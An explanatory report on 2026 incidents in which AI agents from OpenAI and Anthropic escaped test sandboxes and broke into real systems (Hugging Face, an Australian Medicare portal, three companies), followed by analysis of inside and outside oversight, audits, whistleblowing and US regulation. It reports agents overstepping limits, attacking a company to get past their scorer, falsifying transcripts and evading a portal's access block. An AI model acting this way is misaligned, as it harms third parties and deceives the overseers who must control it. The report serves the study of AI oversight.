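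Agents got out onto the internet and were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July, where they took credentials and copied four private code repositories. Along the way, they used an account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name and took over a customer's application hosted by the cloud firm Modal. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

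Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". The intrusion began the previous Saturday, so detection probably took between two and five days. A language model that the company uses to sort its security alerts picked out the attack. Staff then used AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 logged actions. They first tried leading commercial models, but the suppliers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. Hugging Face switched to an openly available model on its own computers. It also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

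By then Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not which model the agent used or who was running it. OpenAI could have supplied this information, but when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, after reading the disclosure, it only asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe.

Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity on its internal systems. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, separately from the Hugging Face attack. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two, and had found one of OpenAI's server names during its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) is based on a talk OpenAI gave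 at a security conference, so it doesn't independently confirm the company's account.

Hugging Face discovered the attack, and together with OpenAI it identified the attacker. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, OpenAI would probably have told it on 20 July, because OpenAI would still have found the credentials. Because of its own monitoring, Hugging Face knew about the attack four to seven days earlier, and it used that time to close the flaws and rebuild the affected machines. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the incident on 21 July.

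### Earlier warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, shows that its staff saw signs of trouble well before July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these signs as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

The incidents began with tasks that the agents couldn't complete. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the internet access.

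On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later the agents' activity overloaded the server and it went down. On 5 July responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, built a replacement and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. The tests resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet know about the message board, or at least didn't understand what it meant.

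A team inside the company had seen the board in May and the responders had understood it in June, but the people who could have kept the tests switched off in July did not have that information. Several times, OpenAI's staff did the first of an overseer's four jobs, which is to see what is happening. But they misjudged how serious it was, and the reports didn't reach people senior enough in the company. An outside evaluator with the same alerts might have judged them differently because it would have had no test results to wait for, but no outsider had access to the alerts.

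OpenAI now says its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but the people on duty also received the 27 June alert, two weeks before the attack, and let the test continue.

### What the outside investigators could examine

The three investigators from METR and Redwood Research had planned one two-day visit to OpenAI's offices at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, the second time to give them fuller records after they had pointed out gaps. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, far more than three people could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

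Wijk and colleagues concluded that the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly looking for information about the program that scored their work. The Decoder had earlier reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. They had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but believed that the scorer would check how they had got them, and they attacked the company to get past that check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on any such check.

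The investigators also found that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained false entries, all small.

The investigation didn't cover how OpenAI had responded. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on the last week of that period. The problems during training in May, the attack on OpenAI's systems on 19 July and the company's internal investigation were all out of scope. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the sequence of missed warnings. Its account is credible because it embarrasses the company, but nobody independent has checked whether it is complete.

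OpenAI also allowed the investigators to include no more than thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in their report. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They admit that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

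### The Medicare statistics portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine and had given it internet access for the task. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent tried a government portal that offers researchers statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal blocked access to some of the information and the agent found a way around the block.

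The agent read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, and the Australian government called the impact relatively minor. The agent may also have visited three other Australian websites, but it appears to have obtained only public information from them.

Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI discovered it, but only because the Hugging Face attack had led the company to search its records of billions of past test and training runs for similar misconduct. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August.

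Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request. Of all the cases, this one has the best documentation of who told whom, because the recipients' records are public as well as the developer's account.

OpenAI's security team had written up the incident internally by 12 August, Australian time. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, took almost 36 hours to begin dealing with the email. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email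 arrived, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

On Australian dates, discovery took 54 days and notification another 29, or 83 in all. (TechRadar's figure of 84 seems to count from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.)

The 29 days are harder to excuse than the 54 because OpenAI already knew by then. It had contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials, and had told the package server's maker about a flaw within a day. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, citing the BBC, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged problems with the company's protocols. The choice of inbox then added a day and a half, and the Australian agencies took another week to pass the message to their leaders.

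The government set up a taskforce for a rapid review and started a forensic investigation with the Signals Directorate's help. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also look into why the government's own systems had missed the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

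### Three break-ins that Anthropic found in two days

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July also led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April.

In each one, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside firm that builds security tests, supplied the test environment. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and the agents went on to attack real companies.

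Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of one company's real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used what it collected to get into a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three companies on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the companies, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic gives only the month of the earliest incident, so the delay before it discovered that incident can only be narrowed to between 85 and 114 days.

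Anthropic had the evidence in its own files all that time. The three incidents involved six runs, about one in every 23,500. If Anthropic had read a random tenth of the transcripts, it would have had a 47% chance of finding at least one of the six runs, and only about a 0.3% chance of finding all three incidents.

Anyone reading the models' reasoning as it appeared would also have had grounds to step in. In all four runs against the first company, Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that publishing the package would be wrong if this were the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, so a reader would have had to distrust that conclusion to intervene. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

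An outsider did stop part of the second incident. PyPI, the public library of Python software where Mythos 5 had put its package, automatically removed the package after about an hour. PyPI's security system handled it like any other malware, and the removal didn't lead anyone to Anthropic.

Irregular's role complicates the case for outside testing. Anthropic uses such partners partly because their tests are more varied than its own and give an independent view of its models. But involving a second company created the misunderstanding that left the connection open. According to Anthropic, neither company knew the connection was open, and either could have found out by reading the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Each may have assumed that the other had checked.

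Anthropic then investigated with Irregular, so the two organisations responsible for the fault were also the first to explain it. They had the necessary records, but neither was independent. Anthropic was also discussing a separate review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts. On 30 July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, but by the end of August it suspected that faulty training tasks had contributed.

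### The delays compared

The table uses Australian dates for the Medicare case. For Anthropic, the delays are for the earliest incident.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Three other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agents | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Access given | A shared package server, but no internet | The internet, for research | A test environment, supposedly without internet |
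| When the agents acted | 11–13 July | 19 June | From April |
| Who first noticed a break-in | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| When the developer found out | 20 July | By 12 August | 24 July |
| When the developer told the victim | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July, for those it could reach |
| Delay before the developer found out | 9 days | 54 days | 85–114 days |
| Further delay before it told the victim | Under a day | 29 days | 3 days |
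| Total delay | 9 days | 83 days | 88–117 days |
| Outside investigators | METR and Redwood Research, plus security firms | Australian government agencies | METR, in discussion at the time of disclosure |

The first column counts nine days from the first intrusion at Hugging Face, which makes OpenAI look quicker than it was. An internal team had seen agents breaking the rules around 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI made the connection.

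Anthropic took longest to discover its earliest incident but told the victims within three days. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach sooner but then took almost a month to send an email. A rule that only sets a deadline for reporting known incidents would have shortened OpenAI's delay in sending the email, but not the time Anthropic took to discover its incident.

### What five break-ins can show

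Insiders were the first to discover four of the five break-ins. However, only the developers could search the agents' records, so this is not strong evidence that internal oversight works better than external oversight would with the same access.

The discoveries also depended on one another. OpenAI searched its old records because of the Hugging Face attack and found the Medicare breach. Anthropic searched because of OpenAI's announcement. Without the events of July, the other four break-ins might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The cases therefore suggest that two developers could find misconduct when they had a reason to look, but hadn't found it before. They are not five separate tests of whether developers notice misconduct.

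The evidence about victims is a little better. Anthropic and OpenAI found four of the break-ins from their own records, so these cases are in the sample whether or not the victim noticed. In three of them, the victim is known to have noticed nothing. Three is still a very small number. Even if victims noticed 63% of such break-ins, and each case were independent, there would be a 5% chance that they missed all three.

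Estimating how many incidents developers miss is even harder. It would require a set of incidents that other people found without the developers' help, and a count of how many of those the developers also found. Only one incident here fits, the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to recognise it.

Some kinds of incident are unlikely to appear in a collection like this. If a victim notices an attack but can't trace it, it will look like ordinary hacking, as the attack on Hugging Face might have if OpenAI hadn't called about the credentials. A developer might also find an incident and not disclose it, or neither side might notice it. The five break-ins are not a full count of agents' misconduct, since METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants the companies to log such incidents systematically,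 which would give researchers a better sample, but the logs would still include only incidents that somebody had noticed.

The conclusions are also limited because none of the five incidents involved a customer's agent at work, such as the invoicing company's coding agent. Four of the break-ins came from security tests in which the developer had told the agents to attack something. The Medicare case is more worrying for an ordinary business, because that agent only had to look up some statistics. A small company would have far fewer records to search than OpenAI or Anthropic, and might have nobody to search them.

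A single case can still disprove a general claim. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw agents misusing a test and didn't stop the test, so a developer's staff won't always step in when they see misuse. Nor can anyone assume that a system's owner will notice an agent breaking in, or that an outside testing firm makes a test safer.

The delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical, because the table includes only incidents that somebody has found. If an agent broke into a system in April 2026 and nobody has noticed yet, that delay is already longer than any in the table.

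## How can inside and outside oversight be combined?

In June 2026, OpenAI's responders saw agents misusing a server and let the test continue. Hugging Face saw only the attack on its own systems but acted on it within days. Invented figures can illustrate what a company gains from having both kinds of overseer. Suppose an inside overseer sees 90% of an agent's misuse but acts on only 60% of what it sees, because stopping the agent delays colleagues' work. It prevents 54% of the misuse (0.9 × 0.6). An outside overseer that sees only 50% but acts on 95% of that prevents 47.5%.

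If the insider's and outsider's misses are independent, about 24% of the misuse (0.46 × 0.525) gets past both, so together they prevent about 76%. But if the outsider catches nothing that the insider misses, the total stays at 54%.

Suppose misuse would cost the company 100 a year on average without any oversight. With independent misses, adding the outsider saves about 22, so the company should give up no more than that in fees and lost exclusive access. Fees of 10 and a 1% chance of a leak costing 1,500 give an expected total of 25, so the company would do better without the outsider. However, 54% only just clears the one-half threshold for using a full-strength agent in the earlier example, so a company that is unsure of its figures may want the extra margin.

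The result depends on which cases the outsider reviews. Out of every 100 cases of misuse, the insider sees 36 but lets them pass, and does not see 10 others.

| What the outsider looks at | Misuse prevented by the two together |
|---|---|
| Only cases the insider stops anyway | 54% |
| Only cases the insider has seen, whatever it did about them | 73% |
| Any case, independently of the insider | 76% |
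| All the cases the insider saw and let pass | 88% |

An outsider who sees nothing new can still add 19 percentage points, because this insider's main weakness is failing to act on what it sees. If the insider instead saw little but acted on all of it, an outsider could help only by looking at things the insider doesn't see.

### Separating the people who run agents from those who check them

A company can also try to raise the share of detected misuse that the insider acts on above 60%. It could send alerts to a security team that has no deadline and reports to the board, whereas OpenAI's monitor alerts the user who is waiting for the agent to finish. If that raised the share to 80%, the insider alone would prevent 72% of misuse, nearly as much as the original insider and outsider together. The outsider would then add only about 13 percentage points.

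The separation also has to cover permissions. If the engineering team can edit the agent's logs or switch off its monitor, it can control what the security team sees. Another team should therefore hold those permissions, and the coding agent should have neither.

This arrangement removes the most direct conflict of interest, but both teams still work for the same company. Their managers may answer to one chief executive who wants the product released. A company with six engineers may not be able to spare a separate team, though it could have engineers check agents they don't use.

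### Auditing the monitors and rechecking a sample

Outsiders can test whether the company's own monitoring works, which takes fewer people than watching the agent themselves. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to do this at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses that agents could have used to avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions.

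A test like this can reveal faults that the monitor's builders have overlooked. It is less useful for showing whether anyone responds to the alerts, and it describes the system on only one date. OpenAI told the researchers that it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company could redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, though they expected later evaluations to be more open.

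Random rechecks test how staff respond to alerts. Kofman and Lawarrée's model uses an occasional outside audit to keep an inside auditor honest, and the reformed system in Gujarat included repeat readings. For AI agents, it makes sense to recheck alerts that staff have dismissed. Suppose a company dismisses 400 alerts a month, 40 of them wrongly. An outsider who rechecks 20 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake, and reviewers know that any dismissal may be rechecked.

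The outsider has to draw the sample, because a company that picks the 20 alerts can pick ones it handled well. Rechecking dismissed alerts also can't find misuse that never raised an alert, so some of the sample should come from ordinary records. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, by Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), describes a similar division of labour in electricity markets and public procurement. Regulators use software to screen large numbers of bids for suspicious patterns, then investigate the flagged cases in depth.

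### Choosing and paying the outsider

The Gujarat reform also stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* see as a threat to independence.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture could therefore put much more than its evaluation fee at risk by giving an unfavourable report. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer from inside while doing other significant business with it. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits, which would use their own funding.

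Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of the bill that passed its first chamber, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payments that depend on the audit's results. However, the developer still picks the auditor and decides whether to rehire it, so the prospect of future fees may influence even an auditor whose current fee is fixed.

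The same bill requires large developers to share the cost of administering the law. Legislators could use a similar levy to pay auditors whom the state assigns by lottery, which would come close to the Gujarat design. The state would then have to resist pressure from the companies, as FAA managers sometimes failed to do with Boeing.

A pool also needs enough competent auditors. The trade association NetChoice, in *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), objected that there are no recognised standards or certified auditors for the safety of frontier models. Reuters reports that developers and evaluators are discussing a measure that would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would worsen the shortage of auditors and could leave a small evaluator dependent on a single company.

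### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for the US Congress to oversee government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain and investigates when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had good reason to prefer fire alarms. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, describes their main attraction as giving legislators information with almost no effort.

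The attack on Hugging Face worked as a fire alarm because it prompted the searches that found the other four break-ins. But people can complain only if they notice the harm and suspect its cause. A customer who receives the wrong refund will probably write in, but the people named on the 40,000 invoices can't complain about a copy they don't know exists. Gailmard makes the same point about legislatures, noting that interest groups may lack the information that matters.

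Routine inspections can find harm that nobody has felt, but they cost money even when nothing is wrong, and a small sample will usually miss rare misconduct. It therefore makes sense to inspect most closely where there are complaints, while keeping some inspections random. The Illinois bill requires annual audits and creates a way for the public to report serious incidents. But officials must review incident reports from developers, whereas they only "may" review those from the public.

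Lawsuits are a slower response, but a court can order a company to produce records that a complainant could not otherwise get. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested these allegations.

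### Protected reporting by staff

Employees can report problems that neither victims nor visiting auditors can see. The Boeing representatives who raised concerns inside the company in 2016 needed a safe way to report them outside it. The Illinois bill forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees for telling state or federal authorities about a substantial danger or a breach of the Act. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting process. Under the bill, anyone who makes a report gets monthly updates, and directors see the reports every quarter, except for those that accuse them.

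The bill's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a problem while doing other work would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The bill also leaves outside auditors and embedded evaluators off the list of people to whom an employee may safely report.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why that omission could matter. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Employees who fear the same treatment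 will tell an evaluator less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

Rewarding whistleblowers can help, as well as protecting them. Idowu and colleagues cite evidence from American financial regulation that paying informants a share of the fines can substantially increase the number of good tips. The Illinois bill caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, so a 10% share would be at most $100,000, which might not persuade somebody with a large shareholding in the company.

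No reporting channel helps if the staff misjudge the danger, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company should give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the proposal. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the proposal immediately, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

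In the invented example, if an embedded evaluator saw 90% of misuse, as the insider does, and still got action on 95% of it, the two together would prevent about 93%, provided their misses were independent. This assumes that the evaluator, which can't stop an agent itself, persuades someone who can to do so.

The two companies have carried out the idea differently. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or work against their developers. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI each have six people.

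| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and records | Internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff on an approved list, and others only after OpenAI has been told |
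| Off limits | Customers' data, legally privileged material and, in general, model architecture | The internal messaging system, and whatever OpenAI withholds for security, trade secrecy or technical reasons |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can redact narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describe METR's access. METR may say publicly that it considers a redaction excessive, but it may not reveal what was redacted. Its team at Anthropic works separately from the rest of METR, so even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team sees.

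At OpenAI, Apollo's assessment lasts four months. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that evaluators approached by an employee who isn't on the list must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm a finding. Still, these rules weaken the main advantage of being inside the building, which is hearing about things an outsider wouldn't have thought to ask about. OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

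The other three agreements at OpenAI are narrow too. METR will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results. Transluce, a non-profit, will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, as thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out, although that was the first job on Amodei's list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve who is on the teams and which staff they speak to.

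Even with full access, outside reviewers can be too few for the job. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company because employee-level access gives them as many documents to read as an employee has. He says that bigger teams examine large banks, and that the examiners rotate.

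Rotating evaluators is meant to keep them from gradually losing their independence. Idowu and colleagues describe "cognitive capture", in which overseers who spend years with an industry come to think as it does without noticing. An embedded evaluator works alongside the people it assesses, learns why each shortcut seemed reasonable, and may hope to work there one day. In the invented example, if the evaluator came to ignore the same alerts as the insider, the share of misuse they catch together would fall back from 93% to 54%, even though both still saw 90% of it.

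Frequent rotation wastes knowledge, because a newcomer may need months to understand the company's systems. Staggering the changes limits the loss. If each member of a team of six stayed for two years and one left every four months, the team would always include someone with at least 20 months' experience. Banning members from taking a job at the company for some time after they leave would give them less reason to please it, though it might put off good candidates.

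Rotating evaluators can't help if the new ones have the same ties as the old ones. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's people, and adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has at Anthropic.

METR's record is evidence against the stronger version of that criticism. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected to the size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. So ties to a company don't always silence an evaluator, but METR wrote that review before any of its staff had desks at Anthropic under the new arrangement.

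### When each overseer leaves the work to another

Several overseers may catch less than expected because each may rely on the others. In Gailmard's model, two principals want the same thing from one agent. Either can pay for an audit, which may reveal how much of the cost of the agent's work is beyond its control. Both principals learn whatever the audit reveals, even if only one paid for it.

Suppose two large customers of the invoicing company would each gain $10,000 from knowing how its coding agent handles their data. If a reliable audit costs $12,000, neither will buy one, although together they would gain $20,000. They agree on what the agent should do. The problem arises only because there are two of them, since a single customer with both their interests would buy the audit.

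Better audits can make matters worse. Suppose an audit costs only $2,000 and succeeds 70% of the time. A second audit is useful only if the first fails and the second succeeds, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 × $10,000, or $2,100, to the customer who buys it.

| Success rate of one audit | Value of a second audit to its buyer | Audits bought | Chance that at least one succeeds | Joint gain after costs |
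|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $2,100 | 2 | 91% | $14,200 |
| 75% | $1,875 | 1 | 75% | $13,000 |

At 75%, the second audit is no longer worth $2,000 to the customer who would pay for it, although it would still be worth $3,750 to the two customers together. One of them stops auditing, and the improvement in quality leaves both knowing less on average. Gailmard proves that this can happen only for some costs and success rates, and that at others the principals buy the right number of audits.

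A private reward can restore the incentive to audit. If the customer who audits also gained $200 in credit or publicity, the second audit would be worth $2,075 to her and she would buy it. Keeping each customer's results from the other would also work, since neither could then rely on the other's audit. Overseers of an AI agent could similarly submit their findings before seeing each other's.

Gailmard's model applies only loosely to METR and Apollo, because they are evaluators with agreed tasks, whereas the principals in the model have their own money at stake. It fits regulators, customers and governments better, since each may decide that METR's published reports are enough. OpenAI's division of work among four evaluators partly avoids this problem, because none of them can expect another to do its part. But it leaves nobody to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, so somebody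 has to be responsible for the whole list of tasks as well as for each task.

### What the rules require

American rules differ a good deal in how far they require an outside check. The table includes two California bills in their 2025 versions.

| Rule | Status | Outside check | Who chooses the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026, with audits from January 2028 | Annual audit | The developer |
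| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, in effect from January 2027 | None required | Not applicable |
| California SB 813 | Introduced in 2025 | Voluntary certification by private bodies that the state approves | The developer |
| California AB 1405 | Introduced in 2025 | A public register of AI auditors | Whoever commissions the audit |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | A partnership with an outside auditor or evaluator | The company |

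SB 315 and the RAISE Act both apply mainly to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Both require these developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the main difference between them is the audit.

The Illinois auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The auditor also has to assess the company's internal controls and whether it has given senior staff the power to enforce them, so the law uses an outsider to check the inside overseers. The developer publishes the report with redactions, and must describe and justify each one as far as it safely can.

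The audit tests whether the developer has complied with the law and its own safety framework. This leaves a large gap, because a company could write a weak framework, follow it, and pass. The fines are also small. The cap for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, compared with a maximum of 3% under the EU's AI Act.

The Illinois bill requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. This deadline probably would not have applied to the Medicare portal breach, where OpenAI delayed for 29 days, because the bill defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the categories require death, injury or a very large loss. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

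The two California bills deal with the supply of auditors. SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection gives developers a reason to volunteer for certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, as factories in Gujarat could under the old system. AB 1405 would have auditors enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. A register would partly answer NetChoice's complaint that nobody certifies auditors, though enrolment doesn't show that an auditor is competent.

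The White House accord is legally the weakest of the five, since a company that ignores it faces no penalty. It may still have had some effect. OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access. But both companies had promised embedded evaluators more than two weeks before they signed the accord, so it is hard to say how much it added.

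None of these rules would require an outside check at the invoicing company, which deploys an AI agent but doesn't train large models. The company would have to arrange one by contract. If it let its largest customers choose the auditor each year and added the fee to their bills, the auditor would depend for its next job on the customers whose records the agent handles.
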